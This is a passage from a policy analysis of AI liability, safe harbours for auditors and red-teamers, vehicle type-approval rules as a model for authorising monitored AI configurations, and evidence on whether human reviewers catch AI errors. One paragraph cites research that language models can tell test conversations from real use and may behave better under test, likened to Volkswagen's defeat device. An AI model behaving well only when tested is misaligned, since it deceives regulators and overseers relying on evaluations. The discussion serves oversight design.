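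In response, the task force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 15 October the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and gave Emil Michael, a senior defence official, the job of designing a reporting system. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

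The threat behind the demand was legal liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Some Democrats in Congress were moving in the same direction. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic AI risks the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). OpenAI had testified for a liability shield six months earlier.

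Then, at a private White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials urged agencies to cap regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer. They argued that the old thresholds for regulatory action after a cyber incident might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing information. The original report appears to be by Maggie Eastland, a Bloomberg journalist, and the trade magazine Insurance Journal carried it as *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland 2026). 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a fuller account in Chinese, attributes the news to an anonymous official and calls the advice a reversal of the October warning.

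Other accounts of the meeting identify different beneficiaries. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a CSIS newsletter refers to companies that are affected by AI-driven cyberattacks and voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), drawing on Reuters, mentions operators in banking, energy and emergency services. These accounts suggest that the advice was at least partly meant to benefit victims of attacks, such as a bank that would otherwise face a regulator's questions about its weak defences. It may also cover the developer whose model carried out the attack, but only the Chinese account clearly presents it that way.

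Leniency for a hacked bank would bring in more reports about what AI systems do in the world, but it would not give developers a reason to run their models where they can monitor them. Leniency for developers might, because it would offset the legal disadvantage of keeping records. In the visa case, the task force used its harshest language about an incident it knew of because the company had searched for it and come forward. A developer that kept no logs of its test runs would have had nothing to disclose.

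Neither version is yet a legal safe harbour. An official's advice to agencies does not bind them, and it does not stop lawsuits by private parties or state attorneys general. It also covers only reporting, so a firm with poor monitoring that happens to discover an incident would qualify as easily as one with good monitoring. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a stronger model for Congress. It bars lawsuits against companies for sharing information about cyber threats, and for monitoring their own systems, in the ways the Act allows. The Act was close to expiring when the task force met.

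On 3 December the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, and the companies have until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord remains non-binding.

### Protection for auditors and outside testers

A safe harbour can also protect people who check AI systems. NTIA's *liability rules and standards*, from the US Commerce Department's advisers on telecommunications and information policy, treats safe harbours as relevant to holding AI companies accountable. It also notes that information about AI systems helps both sides in a lawsuit, since developers can use it to show that their processes were defensible.

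To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, an outside tester has to behave like someone who wants one, and the provider's terms of use usually forbid that. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. To support the promise on accounts, an independent reviewer such as a university could vouch for researchers in advance or handle their appeals.

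These promises matter more as monitoring improves, because a provider that searches its logs well will catch more testers along with the attackers. Testers of an open-weight model don't have this problem, since they can run their own copy. Outsiders therefore need some version of this safe harbour to examine hosted models as freely as open-weight ones. The EU code's ban on retaliation against evaluators provides part of this protection.

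American law gives testers only piecemeal protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime statute, but the policy does not stop a company from suing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt research on the trustworthiness of generative AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned in part that the obstacles to this research came mostly from the companies' control over access to their services, which the exemption would not have changed.

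A company that has its own contractors audit it also risks the report later reaching a claimant. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes reduced penalties under a plan close to Colorado's repealed defence, except that it requires disclosure and outside auditing. Of the American designs, it probably fits monitored use best, because a firm must detect a problem, fix it and disclose it before it gets any reduction.

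### The European approach to liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even if they were not careless. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not for a lost job or a refused loan. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

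The claimant still has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help. Suppose an AI app that calculates insulin doses recommends a dangerous one. If the patient shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes that it was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the app obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

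A maker that followed every rule gets no comparable help. The court takes safety requirements into account in deciding whether the app was as safe as people are entitled to expect, so compliance is only evidence in the maker's favour, which is the lowest grade of protection. The maker has a complete defence if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, but following a voluntary harmonised standard probably does not count, since the maker could have chosen another method. The maker may also escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict that defence.

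The directive therefore works more like Morse's "sure shipwreck" than a safe harbour, although a breach only raises a presumption. In the earlier model, a penalty on unmonitored use preserved a firm's incentive to improve, and the directive has a similar effect, to some extent, where safety law requires logging. A firm without the required logs has less evidence to rebut the presumption, and the missing logs may themselves be the breach that raises it. For high-risk AI systems, this effect will not begin until the AI Act's logging requirement applies, in December 2027 at the earliest. Where no law requires logs, a firm that never kept any has none it could refuse to disclose.

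The Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims over AI in 2022. It would have let courts presume that a firm's breach of a duty of care caused the AI output that did the damage, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims outside product liability, including most discrimination claims, still depend on national law and on other EU rules about the burden of proof.

Under the directive, a manufacturer that keeps control of its product can be liable for longer. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software updates, or from a lack of necessary safety updates, while the product is still under its control. A company that hosts its model and updates it every month therefore stays responsible for each new version. A company that sells a copy of the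 weights and gives up all control can more easily argue that a later defect came from someone else. The directive puts the longer liability on the party that can still see and fix the problem, which encourages that party to take care but does not reward it for having kept control.

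## Type approval and the authorisation of a specified configuration

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defects but does not require approval before sale. For cars in Europe, a public authority must also approve the design of a new model before customers can register the cars. If the car drives itself, the approval also covers where the system may drive, what it records and what the maker reports afterwards. Vehicle law is therefore the closest existing example of a state authorising a monitored configuration. The EU's AI Act largely leaves vehicles to this older system.

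### How a vehicle gets its approval

A manufacturer applies to one country's approval authority, such as the KBA in Germany or the RDW in the Netherlands, and supplies design documents and a vehicle that represents the type. A technical service, which is a testing organisation designated by the authority, tests the vehicle. If the vehicle meets the requirements, the authority grants the approval and gives the type a number. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, vehicles belong to the same type only if they share the system's design and any features that significantly affect its performance. The regulation comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the main international forum on vehicle rules.

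A car that one EU member state has approved can be sold in all of them. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the relevant UN regulation accept each other's approvals of individual systems, such as brakes or automated lane keeping. EU law uses many of these UN regulations, either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules, according to the European Commission (2025).

Recognition spares the maker from repeating the tests in every country. It also lets the maker choose its authority, so a lax authority would affect roads in every country that recognises its approvals. California's SB 813 had a similar weakness, because companies would have chosen their own certifiers. Countries that recognise another's approval also have fewer powers than the one that granted it. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether a passage on authorities' powers in the draft UN rules on automated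 driving also applied to such countries. The British representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from the vehicle-rules tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

The maker must also keep to the approved design. The authority checks beforehand that the maker can build every car to match the type, and it can inspect again during production. The maker issues a certificate of conformity with each car, and the owner needs the certificate to register the car. If production departs from the approved type, the authority can withdraw the approval and notify the other countries. Withdrawal stops sales of new cars, but cars already on the road stay there unless an authority orders a recall.

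### Approval that depends on monitoring

| Rules | Who drives | Monitoring that the rules require | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | The car, with a driver ready to take over | The car checks that the driver is available and records when the system was driving | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | The driver | The car checks the driver's hands or eyes, and the maker monitors the system in use | In force since September 2024 |
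| EU Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | The car | The maker reports incidents and yearly results to the authorities | In force since September 2022 |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving systems | The car | The car stores safety data, and the maker monitors and reports | Adopted, in force from late January 2027 at the earliest |

Regulation 157 was the first of these to let the driver stop watching the road. Its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the car may drive itself, is narrow. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system's maximum permitted speed was 60 km/h at first and has been 130 km/h since January 2023.

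The driver may look away but must be able to take over. The car checks that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and that there have been at least two signs of availability in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a head movement or a touch on the controls. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds at most it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond within about ten seconds, the car slows to a stop.

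The car also records when the system switched on and off, when it prompted the driver to take over, and when it made an emergency manoeuvre. The log contains little else, but after a crash an investigator can use it to establish whether the system or the driver was in control, and legal responsibility depends on that.

Under Regulation 171 the driver remains responsible even when the car steers and brakes. The car monitors whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road, warns the driver if they are not, and eventually stops if the driver does not respond. UNECE acknowledges that current systems cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else, and that better systems make inattention worse because drivers who trust a system supervise it less.

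The EU's rules for driverless cars rely more on the maker. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the approval certificate records the operational design domain, the maximum speed, the software version and any arrangements for remote staff to intervene. The maker must immediately notify the authorities of a critical occurrence, such as a collision in which somebody needs medical help. It has a month to report certain other problems that it needs to fix, including when a car drives outside the approved domain or fails to reach a safe stop. Once a year it must report totals per kilometre or hour driven and show that the system performs as well as it did before approval.

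The EU also limited makers to registering 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for lifting this cap, starting with automated valet parking, in which cars park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. Member states still decide where type-approved driverless vehicles may operate.

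### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, so countries that apply it will accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China. Each country can decide whether to put this model text into its own law.

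Regulation 185 will take longer to come into effect than the month or so UN News expected for the rules. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months.

Both texts rely on a "safety case", a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For instance, a maker might claim that its car stops for a cyclist who has fallen at night, and support the claim with simulations, track tests and road trials. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, authorities can audit the maker, examine whether its simulations are credible and order more tests. The draft set no numerical performance limits, but the system must drive at least as well as a competent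 and careful human.

This gives the authority much more to judge than a brake test does. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, welcomed the safety case but warned US regulators that without independent review it could become a documentation exercise, in which the maker alone decides whether its system is safe. It also asked for a clear way to measure whether a system matches a careful human driver. Some of the UN text is still hard to apply. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that had no provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The forum published guidance for authorities and makers in November.

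After launch, makers must monitor the system, investigate safety problems and report them. The draft required prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant ones and periodic reports on trends. Consumer Reports argued that any American version should also collect the miles driven, because crash counts mean little without them. The EU's yearly reports already include the distance driven.

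### Protection for the person in the driving seat

Type approval determines whether a manufacturer may sell a car. Britain and Germany have added laws that change who is responsible for how it drives.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally in stated locations and circumstances with nobody monitoring it. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. While an authorised feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for offences arising from the driving.

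If the car speeds through roadworks on a motorway where the feature is authorised, the person in the driving seat commits no offence, and the regulator can fine the company or order it to fix the fault. The immunity ends if the car signals that the person must take over and they fail to do so within the time allowed. It does not cover duties such as insuring the car or parking legally. Injured people can claim from the insurer under a 2018 Act, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

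In the earlier model, protecting the firm that monitors also weakened its reasons to improve. The British immunity avoids this problem by protecting the user while leaving the company exposed to liability. The company benefits indirectly, because customers should pay more for a car in which they can legally stop watching the road. In the model's terms, this lowers c, the net cost of running a monitored service, without lowering L, the firm's baseline liability, so a safer system would still save the company money.

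The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A company that withholds safety information or gives false safety information can commit an offence, with heavier penalties if death or serious injury results. Drivers cannot use the immunity yet. The government planned to open permits for pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and to start the full authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027.

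Since 2017, Germany has allowed a driver who uses an approved highly automated system as intended to turn away from the traffic, as long as the driver stays alert enough to take over. A law of July 2021, with detailed rules from 2022, also allows vehicles with no driver. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) must approve the vehicle, the responsible state authority must approve the area where it runs, and a human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely.

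The supervisor does not have to watch every vehicle continuously. If a delivery van meets a blocked lane and cannot continue within its rules, it can stop safely and propose a way round, which the supervisor approves or rejects. The vehicle's keeper must store data about events such as accidents and the supervisor's interventions, and give it to the KBA on request.

German law gives narrower protection than British law. The technical supervisor does not count as the driver, and so is not presumed to be at fault after an accident, as a driver would be. The keeper remains liable without fault and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor, so an injured pedestrian can still claim compensation. The operator's main benefit is permission to run the service.

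### A permit that California narrowed

American car makers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and can sell it without prior safety approval. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate and order a recall later. NHTSA helped to draft the 2026 UN rules, but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not add them to its own regulations. States decide who may run driverless cars on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing and for commercial deployment.

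On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred the driverless taxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to both its deployment and its driverless-testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Earlier corrective actions and restrictions had not kept the cars out of construction zones. Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

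The DMV withdrew only the part of the permission that covered the conditions in which the system had failed. Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, and the restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. The company's overall record would not have justified a complete ban. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November, found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. But that average covers many kinds of road and does not show whether the cars can handle a closed lane.

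Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once in 2026 because of safety problems. When it was later banned from the state's freeways, it went further than the order required and paused freeway rides in all its markets, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo could do this at once because it operates the whole fleet. A maker that had sold the same cars to private owners would have needed a software update or a recall.

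The case also shows a gap in rules that focus on crashes. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems, but the cars in the construction zone did not hit anything. A passing driver filmed the incident with the highway patrol, and the video spread on social media. An authority that relied only on crash reports might not have learned about these failures until somebody had died.

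### Cars that behaved well only in the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The software used clues such as speed, steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully only during a test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

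The United States lets makers certify the safety of their own cars but requires a certificate from the agency for emissions, so authorities on both sides of the Atlantic had approved these cars. The authorities used a fixed laboratory test that every maker knew in advance. Checks on production could not reveal the fraud either, because each car matched the approved type, including its software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the work.

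EU law had already banned such "defeat devices". What it lacked was a good way to find them and an authority willing to act. Several changes followed:

- From September 2017, new models also had to pass an emissions test on the road. Officials had started work on this test before the scandal.
- Makers have had to tell the authority about any strategy that changes how the emission controls work.
- Since September 2020, authorities have had access to the vehicle software and algorithms they consider necessary for their work.
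- Each member state must check cars already on the market, at a rate of at least one for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year.
- The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that car buyers must be able to claim compensation from the maker if an illegal defeat device has caused them damage, even if the car had type approval. Germany's highest civil court then set the damages at between 5% and 15% of the purchase price. Approval before sale therefore does not protect a maker that obtained it with a misleading product. An approval scheme for AI could likewise protect a provider only while its system behaves in use as it did in the test.

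### Which parts carry over to AI models

The operational design domain is the hardest part to copy. A carmaker can describe a motorway by its barriers, speed limit and weather, and the car can often detect that it has left these conditions and stop. A general-purpose model answers questions about medicine, law and computer code from anyone. Two people can send it the same request about a software vulnerability, one to repair a system and the other to attack it, and the wording would not show which was which.

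Approval would fit an AI system with a declared purpose much better. An authority could approve software that sorts chest X-rays from adults, taken on certain machines, in hospitals where a radiologist reviews the results. Using it on children would fall outside the approved domain. The AI Act already regulates high-risk systems according to their intended purpose, although most providers assess their own compliance. For a general-purpose model, an authority could instead specify who may use it and with what safeguards. Anthropic does something similar by offering Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations. When a safeguard on the public version passes a query to a weaker model, it works roughly like a car's safe stop.

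Road regulators can also compare a vehicle with a human driver and count harm per kilometre. No single human is a fair comparison for an AI model that does thousands of jobs, and the worst harms from AI may be too rare to count. Vehicle researchers study rare events partly through near misses. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented work in October that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test which warning signs best distinguish a crash from normal driving. AI regulators would need similar records of attempted misuse and loss of control, but most of that evidence is in companies' private logs.

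Authorities inspect car production because factory faults can make copies of a car differ. Copies of a model's weights are identical, but the businesses that use them add their own instructions, tools and further training, so an authority that approved only the weights would have checked very little of what the public uses. Britain has considered a similar separation for cars, in which a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the cars that carry it. This would avoid repeating the assessment for each car model, but Britain found that the requirements are hard to divide, that a supplier might withhold information from the car maker, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The same benefit and problems apply when a developer sells one AI model to thousands of businesses.

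Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading language models could often tell whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could therefore gain approval without any engineer intending to cheat. Regulators responded to the Volkswagen case by testing cars on the road and taking samples from the market. The equivalent for AI is to compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real sessions. An authority can do this only if somebody has kept the logs, which gives it a practical reason to limit approval to monitored configurations.

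The opacity of AI models seems to be less of an obstacle. Some new driving systems use a single AI model for everything from interpreting camera images to deciding when to turn, and engineers may struggle to explain a mistake afterwards. Japan collected views on these "end-to-end" systems from governments and industry, who broadly agreed that Regulation 185 can apply to them without a special regime but want better explanations of failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A safety case calls for evidence about how the system behaves and a plan for what happens when it goes wrong, without requiring anyone to trace every decision.

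Other features could transfer with few changes. A limit on numbers, like the EU's 1,500 vehicles, would let an authority observe a new AI system with a small group of users first. Authorities could also narrow a permission, as California did, if a hosted model failed at one kind of task, and the company could switch off that function for everyone the same day. Neither the authority nor the developer could switch off a function in downloaded weights. Updates are harder to handle, since hosted models change often and each change raises the question of whether the approval still applies.

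The British approach to liability may be the most useful for steering people towards monitored use. A law could protect a doctor who used an approved diagnostic system within its approved conditions from claims over the system's errors, and make the provider responsible for them. The doctor would have a good reason to choose the approved system over an unlogged model on a laptop, and the provider would still have a reason to improve it. This would work best for professionals, who have licences and insurance to protect. It would have little effect on private users who don't expect to be sued. Their use of an unapproved model at home would also be much harder to notice than an unapproved driverless car on a public road.

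## How laws define monitoring, and whether the defined monitoring is real

A law that approves or rewards only monitored AI use needs a definition of monitoring that an inspector can check. The EU AI Act has one for high-risk systems, spread over four articles that divide the information and the power to act among the provider, the deployer and the person overseeing the system. Other laws simply reduce a firm's duties when a human stays in charge of the decision. In experiments, people often fail to notice when an AI system is wrong, so these laws may reward oversight that catches few errors.

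### Four duties in the EU AI Act

| Article | What it requires | Who holds the information | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logs | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Whoever controls the logs: usually the provider if it hosts the system, otherwise the deployer | Either of them, or an authority that asks for the logs |
| 14, human oversight | The provider designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | The person overseeing it, who mainly sees its outputs | That person |
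| 26, deployers | The deployer follows the instructions, appoints trained overseers with authority, monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months | The deployer | The deployer, which must suspend use and alert the provider and the authority if it finds a serious risk |
| 72, monitoring after sale | The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs | The provider, as far as deployers and other sources supply it | The provider, usually the only party that can change the system |

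Article 12 lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares faces in a station with a police list. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which image led to a match, and who checked the result. Under Article 14, two people must also confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. An inspector can check all this quickly, but with a system that ranks job applicants, the inspector first has to decide which events were worth recording.

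No article of the Act requires anyone to search the logs at a set interval. Deployers monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so a provider that writes thin instructions also reduces what deployers have to do. The provider depends on deployers for much of its data. If a lender's staff keep correcting a credit-scoring system's treatment of self-employed applicants, the lender should pass on relevant information, but the Act sets no format or frequency, and the provider may not hear of the problem until several lenders have had it.

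The duties may also start at different times. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of Article 72 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act's logging requirement for these products starts in August 2028. If the 2026 date is right, makers of these products would have to analyse performance data for two years before the Act requires their systems to record any.

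Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but they may leave much of it open. The scope clause of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (May 2026 draft, submitted for public enquiry) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One maker of triage software could accept one missed emergency in every 1,000 patients and another one in 100, and both might conform if they followed the process. They could not choose a number freely, because the draft expects providers to consider the state of the art and has an annex on evidence for the criteria. But if the Commission cites the standard, both makers could claim the presumption of conformity.

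For logging and human oversight, the draft refers to another draft, prEN 18229-1. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that this text was still a confidential working draft in early 2026. They also argue that AI agents make oversight harder, because an agent takes many steps without asking anyone and its behaviour can drift during use. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

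### Lighter duties when a person stays in charge

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Since 2016 the law has exempted software for health professionals that meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information and support a professional's decisions. Fourth, it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

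FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how a maker can meet this criterion. The software or its labelling should state the software's purpose, the inputs it needs, how its developers built and tested the algorithm, and what is unknown about the particular patient. Software used for urgent decisions can lose the exemption. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it treats the same software as a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this time limit from the third criterion to the fourth without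 defining "time-critical".

The exemption depends on whether the maker intends the software to let doctors review the basis of its advice. Nobody has to show that doctors actually do so, although the FDA says that some developers may need to run usability tests. The exemption also does not require the maker or the hospital to keep logs, measure how often doctors disagree with the software, or report incidents. A maker can therefore avoid device regulation by promising human oversight without meeting most of the five tests for monitored use.

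Similarly, under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a system in one of the Act's sensitive uses escapes the high-risk requirements if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The Act lists four such situations: the system does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, does preparatory work for an assessment, or detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A tool that spots duplicate job applications would probably qualify. One that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics would not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider judges whether its system qualifies and must document its reasons, which an authority can ask to see and can reject.

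Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them significantly. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, usually with safeguards such as human intervention. European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement is not enough to take a decision outside this rule. On that view, a bank's refusals would still be solely automated if an employee just clicked "confirm" on every refusal by an algorithm. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

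Colorado's 2026 law comes closer to a test that an inspector could apply. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a person who suffers an adverse decision in which AI played a material part, such as a refused loan, can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
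- have training for the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand what the system is for, its limits and the main factors behind its output

An inspector can check a reviewer's authority, training and access to information from documents, but can only tell whether the reviewer defaults to the output by looking across many cases. The deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the person can get it only after the decision. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems.

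Most of Colorado's law, for example, does not apply to health providers covered by the federal privacy rules, except in employment decisions. If a Colorado hospital uses decision-support software that qualifies for the FDA exemption, neither the FDA's device rules nor the state's right to human review covers the software's clinical use. The hospital still has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technology, and malpractice law still applies.

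Colorado's separate privacy law distinguishes more levels of human involvement. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, consumers can opt out of profiling for decisions about things like loans and housing. A firm must honour the request if its processing is "solely automated" or "human reviewed", but may refuse if the processing is "human involved" and it gives the consumer certain information. Having a person glance at the result therefore doesn't entitle a firm to refuse, which gives it a strong reason to describe that glance as involvement.

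### Reviewers who miss errors

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) worries about the effects of keeping a human involved, whereas law professors and legislators usually worry that firms will leave the human out. Of the 41 policies Green examined from around the world, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green finds that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and are poor at telling the two apart. Requiring a human then makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and it lets vendors and agencies blame the low-level staff who operate it. Restricting only "solely" automated decisions also encourages firms to add someone to rubber-stamp the results.

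Experiments with medical professionals support much of this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these numbers directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

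Training did not solve the problem in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for about half of the doctors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that these doctors did significantly worse. Doctors like these could satisfy a law that accepts training as evidence of oversight, as Colorado's partly does.

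The FDA exemption relies on showing the basis of the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested something close to that in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). 46 physicians from 21 countries first answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the assistance, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

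When a doctor had the right answer and the system had the wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 92% of cases (23 of 25) if none of the sources seemed to support the system, but in only 34.8% (8 of 23) if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. But the result is a problem for a rule that treats visible reasoning as protection, since a plausible source can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

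### Measuring the reviewer

Green's criticism applies most strongly to laws that assume reviewers are effective. Some reviewers are, at least partly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance on AI and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence of over-reliance was much weaker where experts did their own kind of work. In a trial of Google's medical model AMIE, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant invented or false statements in 6.5% of the model's answers. Doctors who used the model usually noticed these statements and made fewer errors overall. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses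 with AI help. The help corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9.1% of cases, and it improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

These trials mostly test whether doctors do better with AI than without it. A law that rewards oversight should be based on the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches, because a system that is right 99% of the time can improve a doctor's average even if the doctor catches none of its mistakes. The way to measure this share is to plant errors, as airport security does when it adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A hospital could do the same with fictional patients in a training copy of the software, and a statute could require a minimum catch rate before the firm gets any protection.

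Catching errors also takes time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. In an office that handles 1,000 cases a day, the first system would need 96 more reviews. At five minutes each, those would take eight hours, a full day's work for one more reviewer. A law that required "a human reviewer" would treat the two systems alike. A law could instead cap the number of cases per reviewer, based on tests of the system in use.

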